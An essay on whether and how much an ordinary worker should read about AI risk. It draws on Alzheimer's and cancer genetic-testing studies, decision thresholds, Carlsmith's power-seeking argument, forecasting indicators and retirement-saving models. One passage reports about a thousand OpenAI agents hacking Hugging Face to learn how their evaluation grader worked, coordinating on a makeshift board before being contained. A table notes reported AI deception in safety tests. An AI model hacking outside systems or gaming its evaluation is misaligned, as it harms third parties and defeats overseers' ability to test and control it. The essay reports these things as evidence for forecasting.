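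*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in which 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's gave blood after a long session with a genetic counsellor. The researchers then picked 111 at random to learn their result. The other 51 saw only the average risk for people of their age and sex who had a parent or sibling with the disease. Over the following year, on a scale from 0 to 63, average anxiety was 4.5 among those who learned their result and 4.4 among those who didn't. On a scale from 0 to 60, average depression was 8.8 and 8.7.

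These averages mix good news with bad. The following scores measure distress about the test itself, on a scale from 0 to 75. A score of 20 or more may indicate serious distress, and the researchers treated a difference of five points as large enough to matter.

| Time since the session | Learned they had ε4 (53 people) | Learned they did not (58 people) | Received no result (51 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
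| 6 weeks | 9.4 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 8.6 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 12 months | 8.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 |

At six weeks the carriers scored 2.7 points higher than people without a result. At six months they scored slightly lower, and after a year less than a point higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference of more than five points at six weeks. Good news had a clearer effect, with non-carriers scoring 4.7 points lower than people without a result at six months.

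These volunteers don't look much like Kőszegi's information-averse patient, since if anything they gained more from good news than they lost from bad. But the comparison may make the test look better than it is. The 51 people without a result had gone through the preparation hoping to get one, and some of their distress may have been annoyance that they didn't. Also, 16% of them dropped out of the study, compared with 5% of the 111 who got a result.

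The results look worse when studies ask about particular feelings. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* includes a 2005 study by Romero and colleagues, who asked 76 people how they felt after learning their APOE result. Of the 27 carriers, eight felt depressed after one month, five after four months and four after ten months. None of the non-carriers did at any point. In interviews with REVEAL participants, 4 of 17 carriers said they felt relieved because their risk was lower than they had imagined. The bookkeeper might also feel relieved if her vague idea of AI is worse than anything she reads.

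Bad news can do harm that a mood questionnaire doesn't detect. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* describes studies in which people who learned their APOE result came to think worse of their memories and did worse on memory tests. Similarly, a bookkeeper who expects AI to replace her might put less effort into her work while still feeling cheerful. The same review also describes useful planning by carriers in the United States, who were more likely than non-carriers to plan to buy long-term care insurance.

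People seem to cope better with bad news when they can do something about the danger. In a later REVEAL trial, some participants also learned that ε4 is associated with heart disease. MDedge's *Disclosing both heart, Alzheimer's risks during APOE testing found safe* reports that carriers who heard about both diseases were less distressed than those who heard only about Alzheimer's, and made more changes to their health habits. A likely reason is that people know how to look after their hearts. If so, the bookkeeper may find bad news about her job easier to live with than bad news about human extinction, because she can retrain.

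### The people these studies missed

The main weakness of all this evidence is that people who choose a test may cope better than people who refuse it. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because it comes after the volunteers have selected themselves. In the 2009 trial, 301 people took part in an opening telephone interview. 118 dropped out before giving blood, and another 12 before random assignment. The researchers excluded nine more, seven for low scores on mental tests and two because they were too depressed. The remaining 162 had nearly 17 years of education on average, and 94% were white.

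The people who stayed were also unusually calm. Their average anxiety at the start was below 5 on the 63-point scale, and those who were more anxious or depressed at the start were more likely to be so afterwards. The later trials had similar rules, and turned away anybody who scored above 25 for anxiety or above 26 for depression, according to *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a severely anxious person would react.

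The reassuring averages also provide little evidence about the effects of the worst news, because they come almost entirely from people who received milder news. Only three people in the 2009 trial learned that they had two copies of ε4, which carries the highest risk. Two of them later had scores high enough for the researchers to check on them, compared with 11 of the other 159 participants. Both blamed other troubles in their lives, as did everyone else the researchers checked on, and three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

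Researchers also know little about people who refuse. *Maintaining psychological well-being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* points out that they may have little contact with clinics, so studies have largely ignored them. Kirsten, the blogger who doesn't want to talk about AI, would be in this group, and she may be right that she would take the news badly. The trials are better evidence about someone who is curious but a little apprehensive.

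A year is also a short time to follow people. Some studies of the breast cancer genes ran longer, and *Assessing Psychological Morbidity in Cancer-Unaffected BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variant Carriers* reports that their results were mixed. In two of them, carriers were less distressed than relatives who had not taken the test. In two others, distress rose between the test and a follow-up one or three years later. One study found that after three years, almost 20% of participants were above the level that signals a clinical problem.

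### What the distress would cost the bookkeeper

How long the distress lasts matters more to her decision than how bad the first weeks are. In the main example, reading gains her 1.8 points and has a 30% chance of alarming her. Suppose an alarm lowers her wellbeing by 25 points for six months. Averaged over the fifteen years she is planning for, that is a loss of about 0.8 points. Since she has only a 30% chance of suffering it, the expected loss is 0.25 points, and she should still read. Distress that severe would have to last more than three and a half years to cancel the gain.

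The medical studies suggest that the distress would be milder and shorter for most volunteers, but they don't rule out that it would last years for a minority. If the bookkeeper has been seriously depressed in the last few years, she has a good reason to leave the reading to someone else, or at least not to do it alone.

### How people have taken the news about AI

Much less is known about distress over AI, and most of the evidence is self-reported. The newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but people can do that without becoming more distressed.

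One contributor to an effective altruism forum did take the news badly. Over a few months, this person came to expect transformative AI about twenty years sooner than before, and started seeing a counsellor. They compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis, with its uncertainty and loneliness, and found that antidepressants helped. The practical changes they made were fairly modest for someone who felt this way. They kept saving for retirement but spent more freely, gave more parties for friends and family, and began moving into work on AI.

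Others seem hardly troubled. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, an article by Ozy Brennan for the magazine Asterisk, draws on interviews with people who expect superintelligent AI soon and are calm about it. It quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people working on existential risks. Gray says he has three terminal conditions: ageing, which he was born with; multiple sclerosis, which he acquired later; and AI. He isn't very worried about his physical decline because he is pretty sure the robots will kill him first.

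Ozy objected that, according to actuarial tables, a person of Ozy's age can expect to live another 47 years, and that it would be upsetting to find out there were only five. The interviewees thought this naive, because Ozy had always lived with the risk of dying in a car accident, of cancer or in a nuclear war. They agreed that a high chance of dying soon is worse than a low one, but saw AI as a much worse form of a familiar problem.

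Some of Ozy's readers were not consoled. One takes comfort in thinking that people will remember their work, and an AI that destroyed everything would take that away too. Death has always threatened people individually, so accepting their own may not prepare them for everyone's. Another reader wondered whether the interviewees really believed what they said, since they had changed so little about their lives and their friends might expect them to hold such views. But the same reader thought they might have changed little because drastic changes could turn out badly if the forecast was wrong, or because holidays and looking after children were the best use of the time anyway.

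The worry that a forecast may be wrong fits fairly well with the idea that drastic changes to one's life make sense only above some probability of disaster. A person can be badly frightened by a probability and still be right to keep her job, because she will need the income if the disaster doesn't come. Modest changes are therefore poor evidence that someone is either insincere or calm.

All of these people volunteered their stories. Ozy chose interviewees for their calm, while a forum discussion of shortening timelines is likely to attract people who are struggling with them. The accounts show that well-informed people can react in very different ways, but they can't show how common each reaction is or how someone outside these circles would feel.

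### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The medical evidence gives little sign that a probability is easier to bear than a certainty, or that the suspense makes it harder. Before 1993, clinics tested for Huntington's using the DNA of a patient's relatives, and could tell her only whether her risk was higher or lower than she had thought. Almqvist and colleagues found that severe reactions were no more or less frequent after these results than after definite ones. The 2022 review of Alzheimer's testing describes similar, low levels of distress after a result that raises the risk of a disease and after one that makes it certain.

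But even those probabilities came from a laboratory that patients had reason to trust. The bookkeeper's would come from her own reading, or from forecasters who disagree with one another. Doubt may soften an alarming answer, but she can doubt a reassuring one just as easily. Much of the benefit in the trials went to people who got good news and could stop wondering. If her reading lowers her credence in upheaval to 0.09, she will still have some reason to wonder, so she may feel less relief than the non-carriers did.

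The bookkeeper also won't receive all her news at once. A person who learns that she carries ε4 can spend the next year getting used to it, because the result will not change. Someone who got used to the AI Futures Project's forecasts in April 2026 had to face much earlier dates that November. Even if the bookkeeper's credence falls as often as it rises, each rise could upset her again. Suppose that after a first alarm, later headlines kept her equally distressed for half of the fifteen years. She would then lose 12.5 points from the alarm, or 3.75 in expectation, about twice what she gains from reading.

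It is unclear how much of that distress she could avoid by not reading, since headlines also reach people who have never looked into the subject. Headlines may even upset her more if she doesn't know which of them matter. But she can control how often she looks for more news.

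## How much to investigate, and which questions to ask

The bookkeeper can limit the time and distress if she decides beforehand what she wants to find out. "Is AI dangerous?" is too big a question for a few evenings, and most answers to it wouldn't change her plans. She should start with the decisions she has to make and then choose questions whose answers could affect them.

She should take the retraining course if her chance of losing her work to AI is above one in six, and follow the adapted plan if the chance of upheaval is above one in three. She doesn't need to consider anything she would do in any case.

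Next she can ask which answers would take her past a threshold. Much of the writing on AI risk is about catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe accounts for 0.02 of her 0.2 credence in upheaval. If she read for weeks and raised that figure to 0.10, with everything else unchanged, her credence in upheaval would be 0.28 and she would keep to the ordinary plan. But if she found that AI was likely to take over most office work within ten years, she would pass both thresholds. For these two decisions, she should read about how fast AI is learning to do jobs like hers rather than about catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety would need to investigate different questions.

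### When to stop

She should keep reading as long as the expected gain from another hour is greater than the loss in time and distress. Her total expected loss should never exceed the 6 points that perfect information is worth to her at the start.

Suppose she reads in five-hour rounds, each as reliable as the good inquiry in the main example and each using evidence that the earlier rounds didn't.

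| Results so far | Her credence in upheaval | Expected gain from one more round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Reassured | 0.09 | 0 |
| Alarmed | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Alarmed, then reassured | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Alarmed twice | 0.75 | 0 |

If the first round reassures her, an alarm in the second would only bring her to 0.25, so the second can't change her plan. If the first round alarms her, the second is worth more than the first was, because she is about to change her life over an alarm that is more likely false than true, and a reassuring second round would stop her. After two alarms, one reassuring round would no longer change her mind. So reading is worth most to her when she is close to her threshold.

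She should apply the rule to the smallest amount of reading that could change her plan, rather than to each hour separately. One hour alone may be too short to change her plan, and so worth nothing, even though five hours together are worth 1.8 points. After a reassuring first round, one more round is worth nothing, but two more are worth about 0.7 points, because two alarms in a row would take her to 0.53.

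The time itself is a small loss to her. With three free hours a day, she has about 16,000 in fifteen years. Even if all 100 points on her scale came from her free time, giving up ten hours would lose her only 0.06 points, and she would have to read for nearly 1,000 hours to lose 6. She will run out of new evidence long before that. After a few evenings, most of what she finds will repeat arguments she already knows, and a round that only repeats them gains her nothing. She may also stop earlier if the distress of another week on the subject would outweigh the 2.2 points she could gain.

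### A month of investigation in 2017

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer with friends in both effective altruism and machine learning, wanted to know why the two groups disagreed so much about AI. In *Looking into AI Risk* (2017) he listed the decisions that an answer could affect. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was encouraging many people to work on AI risk. If he still thought this was a poor use of their time, he might persuade some of them to do something else. If he changed his mind, he might persuade his friends in machine learning, and would consider working on AI risk himself.

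He noticed at once that all but one of the writers on his reading list thought AI risk should be a priority, so he asked his readers to suggest machine learning experts who disagreed.

He had planned to spend a few days on this but spent most of July. Besides reading, he talked to researchers including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. When he wrote his *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), a little over a week in, he had found that people disagreed mainly about three things: whether advanced AI would resemble existing systems, whether theorists could make progress without testing their ideas on real systems, and whether anyone could trust an AI without a proof that it was safe.

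He also tested his guess that researchers who thought it too early to work on AI risk simply expected advanced AI to come later than the others did. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) he reported that this was wrong. He was at the start of his third week, thought he was "hitting diminishing returns", and had found that he didn't much like working on such questions alone.

In his final post, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (September 2017), he was not convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. Some of the people he heard from thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to go well, and others thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go badly. He believed it was possible to understand the questions better, but only with a much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

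He was probably right to stop. In another week he would have gathered more expert opinions, and he had no good way to choose between them. But a month's work seems to have barely changed either of his decisions. He might have saved some of that time by asking at the start what he would do if the experts disagreed, which was likely, since their disagreement had prompted the project.

### Taking the question apart

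When experts disagree about a question, it can help to find out which part of it they disagree about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines one way that AI might lead to catastrophe by 2070. He divides the argument into six premises and judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
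2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

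The chance that all six premises are true is the product of their probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which is what you get if each premise has a probability of about 61%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A probability of about 68% for each premise would be enough for that, so a small increase in every probability can double the result. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. Both figures are also outdated, since they predate the release of ChatGPT.

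The list is more useful for deciding what to read. Suppose someone gives five of the premises 0.9 each and the other one 0.1, for a combined probability of about 0.06. Raising the doubtful premise to 0.3 would triple that figure, while becoming certain of one of the others would raise it only to 0.066. She should therefore spend her time on the premise she doubts. She may be able to divide it into claims that are easier to test. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

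The bookkeeper can treat her own job in the same way. She might give a probability of 0.5 that AI will do the accounts accurately enough within ten years, 0.4 that firms like hers will trust it with the work if it does, and 0.5 that it will cost less than she does if they trust it. Multiplying these gives 0.1, her credence when she first considered the course. Becoming sure of any one of the three would raise it above one in six. The question about trust is probably the easiest to look into. She could telephone a few firms that have tried the software, and an hour of calls may well help her more than a long essay on superintelligence.

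A well-known problem with multiplying premises is that almost anything looks unlikely once you divide it into enough steps. Six premises at 0.6 give a little under 5%, and twelve give 0.2%, even if the twelve describe the same scenario in more detail. This happens partly because people are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 0.99, and because they forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. If two events each have a probability of 0.5, but the second has a probability of 0.9 when the first happens, the chance of both is 0.45, not 0.25. The product also covers only one route to the outcome, and Carlsmith acknowledges that there are other ways to worry about AI.

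The reply is that multiplication is still correct, and these are mistakes in choosing the probabilities. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the product if a person judges each step assuming the earlier ones are true and is willing to use probabilities close to 1. Carlsmith states his premises in this conditional form, and added an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps. A reader can also check her estimate by listing everything that has to go right for AI to be safe and multiplying those probabilities. If she gets 5% for safety from this list and 5% for catastrophe from the original one, she has made a mistake.

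### Alarm that a person can see coming

A person's expected later credence equals her present one, which limits how likely she can think a large rise is. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that her credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If she starts at p and has a chance q of reaching 10p, those cases alone add 10pq to her expected credence. Since that expectation equals p, 10pq can't be more than p, so q is at most one tenth.

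This is a strict requirement for people who dismiss the subject. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million has to be at least 99.9% sure that she will never put it as high as one in a thousand, however AI develops over the next thirty years. Few people would bet at those odds. The bookkeeper, whose probability is now 0.2, can give at most a 60% chance that it will ever reach her threshold of one third.

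Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because a distant danger doesn't feel real to them. When someone told him about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He came to take the argument seriously, but the danger still felt abstract, and for years he counted that feeling as a reason for doubt. Then new AI systems kept surprising him emotionally, even though they were about as good as he had expected. He compares this to a patient who always knew she would die, but who sees her life differently after learning from a scan that she has months to live. He thinks anyone who expects to worry more once the danger becomes vivid should worry more now.

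The bookkeeper can try this by imagining a morning when software closes the month's accounts without her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of such a morning in the next few years. If it came, she would put the probability of upheaval at 0.6; otherwise, she would put it at 0.1. Her credence today should be the average of the two, 0.35, which is above her threshold. She would have reached the adapted plan by making her beliefs consistent, without reading anything.

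Some rises in worry are predictable and still reasonable. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that very capable AI will arrive by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. His credence in catastrophe is now 8%. It will probably rise to 10% when the AI arrives, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall to zero instead, so the average of his possible future credences is still 8%. The AI's arrival alone would not justify a rise from 8% to 40%.

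The later, vivid alarm could also be the mistake. In the Future of Life Institute's June 2023 podcast *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, the interviewer asked why an impressive chatbot should make anyone think AI more dangerous, and whether a long run of harmless releases should be reassuring. Carlsmith answered that a more capable system can do more harm, other things being equal. He gave harmless releases little weight because the worry had always been about systems above a level of ability that none had yet reached. That is consistent, but it rules out the evidence that would most naturally reassure people. He did accept that great progress in understanding and controlling AI systems could leave him less worried overall. A person who takes his advice should write down in advance what would lower her credence as well as what would raise it.

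### Which answers would move an estimate most

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such evidence systematically. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. For a selection of these, eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts estimated the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened. The superforecasters' initial estimates of the chance of extinction averaged 0.25%, and the experts' about 17%.

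A question ranks high if learning the answer would, on average, change the estimate a lot. The table below gives the average probability of four of the events, and the average factor by which people would multiply their estimate of extinction if each event happened.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6%, ×23 | Not asked | Has not happened |
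| AI cuts many people off from their money, votes, travel, internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16%, ×13 | 37%, ×1.9 | Open |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38%, ×2.4 | 54%, ×1.4 | Arguably has happened |
| Investigators or a leading company find that one of its AI systems behaved deceptively | 2030 | 32%, ×3.2 | 66%, ×1.1 | Probably has happened |

The first event had the highest score among superforecasters. Both groups ranked the second event highest among the questions with a 2030 deadline, but its factor of 13 comes mostly from one superforecaster, whose forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 10%.

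The question about power-seeking counts hacking that an AI does on its own initiative. According to the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* (2026), about a thousand OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 to find out how the grader in their own evaluation worked. They coordinated the attack on an improvised message board, and OpenAI then moved to contain them. The hacking clearly qualifies, but whoever judges the question will have to decide whether OpenAI's response counts as trying to disable the system. For the question about deception, it is enough that a leading AI company publicly reports deception in one of its best systems, and companies have described it in safety tests of their own models.

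If the power-seeking question has been answered, the superforecasters' average estimate should rise very roughly from 0.25% to 0.6%, and the experts' from 17% to 24%. Both might rise further, because the two groups were judging an event that could come as late as 2050, and this one came 24 years before that. But a frightening incident can also make people more careful. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought a warning of this general kind would make extinction more likely, when it might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the participants in its eight-week study who were worried about AI would have been less worried after a series of escalating disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

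With so few people, the exact ranking means little, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The contrast with popular questions is somewhat firmer. For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the AI questions that drew the most users on two forecasting sites. Some of those popular questions, such as whether AI will make a full-length film or a chatbot will beat a chess grandmaster, scored practically zero, which makes them nearly useless for judging the danger.

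The ranking is less helpful to the bookkeeper than to a policymaker, because it measures changes in belief about extinction, whether or not they would change a decision. A rise from 0.25% to 0.6% crosses neither of her thresholds. If she wants to follow the institute's questions anyway, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators.

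### A plan for ten hours

Ten hours is enough for two rounds of reading, with some overlap between them. The bookkeeper could divide the time as follows.

1. **The first hour.** She writes down her two decisions, their thresholds, and her present credences. She also writes what she will do if the experts disagree, for instance keep to the ordinary plan unless she ends above one third.
2. **Three hours on the case for large and early change.** She reads the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, looking for the steps she doubts most. She writes down her credence again before going on.
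3. **Three hours on the case against.** She gives the same attention to someone who believes that side, such as Naam on why AI handles shorter tasks in real work than in tests. If each case persuades her while she is reading it, she should stay close to where she began.
4. **One hour on her own trade.** She asks firms that use AI for their accounts what it does, what it costs and who checks it.
5. **One hour to settle on a credence.** She writes down a number for each decision, with her two or three main reasons, and compares it with her thresholds. If she is just past one, she might wait a week and look at the number again before spending any money.
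6. **The last hour on what would reopen the question.** She lists a few events, and beside each one the direction and rough size of the change it would justify.

Her list of developments to watch for should include good news as well as bad. If two firms the size of her employer hand their bookkeeping to AI, she reconsiders the course. If the superhuman researcher described by the AI Futures Project arrives in 2027, she reconsiders the whole plan. She lowers her credence in upheaval if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, or if firms that tried AI for their accounts go back to employing people.

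She should also set a date for reviewing the page, perhaps in six months, because the forecasts of 2026 changed a good deal between April and November. Until then she can ignore any headline that isn't about something on her list. If she has already adapted, she should be just as ready to reverse the change when the evidence no longer supports it. Reversing it will be easier if she has kept her job while retraining.

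## How much to save

Saving is a matter of degree, unlike the bookkeeper's choice so far between two whole plans. She can put 5% of her pay into her pension, or 15%, and change the figure next year. People who take AI seriously give opposite advice about how much to save, depending largely on whether they have catastrophe, abundance or displacement in mind.

### Four kinds of advice

Some people save little because they don't expect to need the money. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) quotes Nate Soares, who doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around by then.

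Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots eventually to outnumber people. In his view, goods and services would then be so plentiful that everyone could have an income large enough to buy whatever they want, and living standards would no longer depend on wages or savings. He admits that he is more optimistic than most people, and that a world where nobody needs to work might bring unrest and a crisis of meaning.

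The two views can also be combined. A contributor to an online forum expects AI to turn out either very well or very badly, and advises people in their thirties or younger that a dollar will usually do them more good now than after 2050. For example, a holiday in Italy in 2040 will add little to their already comfortable lives if AI goes well, and they may have died by then if it goes badly.

Others would save about as much as before. Mowshowitz recommends saving most, but not all, of what one would have saved without AI, because an ordinary future could still happen and starting with capital would be very important in some of the strange ones. He prefers to call this building up assets rather than saving for retirement, since the money is useful whether or not anyone retires. He also thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a month or so and then feels empty, though he would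 bring forward the few things a person most wants to do.

Allison Schrager, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, replied to Musk in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. She calls herself an AI optimist and says she has bet on AI through her index fund, which holds shares across the economy. But she doesn't believe that AI can suspend the basic laws of economics, and she tells readers not to count on an abundance that makes saving unnecessary.

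A contributor to an effective altruism forum proposes a simple rule of thumb between these positions. Under this rule, people estimate the probability that transformative AI will not arrive before they plan to retire, and save that fraction of what they would otherwise save. Someone who puts the probability at 60% and would normally save $10,000 a year would save $6,000. The contributor suspects that the right figure is somewhat higher, and makes exceptions for people whose employers add to their savings and for those who expect AI to take their jobs soon.

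The remaining advice is to save more. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) considers large savings critical because he expects wages to collapse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work people can do.) He still recommended saving more in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025).

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages could collapse. Workers rely on machines, buildings and railways. If AI adds workers much faster than people can build these, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages fall. In a common textbook formula, if capital earns 36% of national income and AI multiplies the workforce by a hundred while the stock of capital and the technology stay the same, wages fall by about 81% and the return on each unit of capital becomes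 19 times as high. In practice people would build more capital and AI would improve the technology, so this shows only what could happen if the workforce grew much faster than both.

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concludes more broadly that people who say money won't matter are most likely wrong. If AI can replace labour, those who own factories and data centres will no longer need other people to work in them, and society will have less reason to look after people whose work it doesn't need. The essay's main concern is humanity's position as a whole, more than inequality between rich and poor. The implication for an individual is similar, because someone who can't sell her labour has to live on what she owns or what others choose to give her.

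### A retirement that may not happen

We can test the advice to save less with a small model. A worker earns 1 now and retires in the next period, when she lives only on her savings, which earn no interest. Her well-being in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so each doubling of her spending adds the same amount of well-being, and an extra dollar does her twice as much good if she is spending half as much.

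With probability q she will need her savings. Otherwise she will be dead, or so well provided for that they make no difference. If she saves a share s of her pay, the part of her expected well-being that depends on s is

ln(1 − s) + q × ln(s).

Saving a little more lowers her well-being now at the rate 1/(1 − s) and raises her expected well-being later at the rate q/s. These two rates are equal at the best level of saving, so s = q/(1 + q).

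If she is certain to need the money, she should save half her pay. That is far more than most people save, because her retirement is as long as her career. The last two columns of the table are for someone who works for forty years, has to pay for only ten years of retirement, and would normally save 20%.

| Chance of needing the savings | Best rate | Proportional rule | Best rate with a short retirement | Proportional rule with a short retirement |
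|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 40% | 16.7% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% | 11.1% | 10% |

The proportional rule reduces saving too much. The less the worker saves, the poorer she will be if she does retire, and the more each dollar would then be worth to her. So when the chance of needing the money halves, she should cut her saving by less than half.

Still, the mistake is small. If she has a 50% chance of needing the savings, and work and retirement are equally long, following the rule is as bad for her as saving at the best rate but losing 2.6% of her spending while working. Ignoring AI and continuing to save half her pay would be as bad as losing 8.1%. For the person with a short retirement, the rule is off by about one percentage point.

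A more serious fault is that the rule uses the probability that transformative AI arrives, when it should use the probability that the worker will need her savings. She might need them even if AI arrives, because, as the author concedes, public payments might be small or never come. Suppose she thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving before she retires, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance that nobody will provide for her. She then has a 75% chance of needing the money, and her best savings rate is 43%, compared with 25% under the rule.

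A different argument for saving is that shares might grow a thousandfold once AI takes off, so that $1,000 invested now could be $1 million in 2040. In this model, a known return doesn't change the best savings rate, because multiplying her savings by a thousand adds the same amount to her well-being whether she saved a lot or a little. (If poverty hurts more than the logarithm implies, high returns would even be a reason to save less, since a smaller sum would be enough.) One participant in the forum discussion about Italy wanted the money to buy a share of other galaxies. The reply was that this would require a very particular future, in which a few people have enough power to shut billions of others out of space for good but still respect the claims of small shareholders.

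### A wage that may stop

People who recommend saving more are worried about displacement before retirement, which the model so far leaves out. Suppose another worker earns 1 now and expects to earn 1 again in the next period. Savings earn no interest, so she has no reason to move money between periods and saves nothing.

Now give her a 10% chance that AI displaces her, so that she earns nothing in the next period and has to live on her savings. Give her also a 20% chance that savings become useless, through catastrophe or abundance. In the remaining 70% of cases her wage continues. She should choose s to maximise

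ln(1 − s) + 0.7 × ln(1 + s) + 0.1 × ln(s).

The best rate is one sixth of her pay, or about 17%. She had been saving nothing, and she should now save this much even though her savings are twice as likely to become useless as to be all she has.

| Chance of displacement | Chance that savings become useless | Best saving rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | −11% (she should borrow) |
| 10% | 0 | 20% |
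| 10% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 13% |

The two risks have such different effects because the chance that savings become useless reduces the benefit of saving only in proportion, while displacement makes each saved dollar much more valuable. If there is a 20% chance that a dollar will do her no good later, she should count its benefit at 80% of what it would otherwise be. If she has saved a sixth of her pay and keeps her job, she will have 7/6 of her pay to spend. If she loses her job, she will have only 1/6, and each extra dollar will do her seven times as much good. At that rate of saving, a 10% chance of displacement gives her as much reason to save as the 70% chance that nothing changes.

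This goes against Musk's advice even if he is right about where AI is heading. He expects white-collar jobs to go first, and thinks AI could already do half or more of them. If the bookkeeper loses her job in 2029 and the generous public income begins in 2034, she will need enough savings to live on for five years. Someone who expects catastrophe in the 2030s could also face years without income before it comes.

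The result depends heavily on the assumption that a displaced worker has only savings to live on. On a logarithmic scale, well-being falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so a worker with any chance of having no income should save something. Most people have some protection, such as unemployment pay or a partner's wage. If such support would replace a fifth of the bookkeeper's pay, her best saving rate falls to about 5%. If it would replace more than a third, she shouldn't save at all. She should find out how much support she would receive if she lost her job, and for how long, before deciding how much to save.

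The model also treats the present and the future as equally long, but she may lose her job to AI before she has saved much. Someone who saves a sixth of her pay and spends the rest could live the same way for 2.4 months on each year's savings, or for a year after five years of saving. Saving a few extra percent of her pay won't support her for decades without work, though it could give her time to retrain, move or wait for a government to act. The money may also buy more than it would today if AI makes most goods cheap, although housing could stay expensive because the supply of land is fixed.

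Someone who favours saving little can point out that forecasts of AI in the next five or ten years will soon prove right or wrong, and that she can resume her pension contributions if they are wrong. Suppose she would normally save 10% of her pay for thirty years. If she pauses for five, she can reach the same total, ignoring interest, by saving 12% for the remaining twenty-five. Waiting for better evidence therefore costs her fairly little if she is saving only for old age. But if she loses her job during the pause, it will have left her without savings when she needs them.

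It makes sense for the bookkeeper to treat the two kinds of saving separately. She can reasonably save a little less for her seventies, as Mowshowitz suggests, because she may never need the money. If she has poor protection against losing her job, she should save more for use in the next ten years. Her total saving might go up or down, and either would be a sensible response to the same forecasts.

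### When wealth buys a share of AI

The workers in these examples save for things they will need. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, considers another motive in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). Maresca supposes that when AI takes over all work, the income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI, and that richer households control more of the AI. People who expect this have a reason to save more, so that they are richer than other households when it happens.

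In his model every household starts with the same wealth and the same beliefs. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives and by 30% a year afterwards. The total amount of labour stays fixed, so each unit of AI labour simply takes the place of human labour. A household's share of that labour depends on its wealth k compared with the average wealth K, raised to a power λ:

household's share = (k/K)^λ ÷ the average of (k/K)^λ over all households.

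If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labour regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more, and if λ is 4, about 46% more.

A household deciding whether to keep another dollar of wealth into next year counts the ordinary return on it plus an extra benefit:

extra benefit = p × (λ/k) × W.

Here p is the chance that transformative AI arrives next year, and W is what the household's later income from AI labour is worth to it today. Because that income continues forever, W can be large compared with what the household owns now, so the extra benefit can be considerable even if p is only a few percent.

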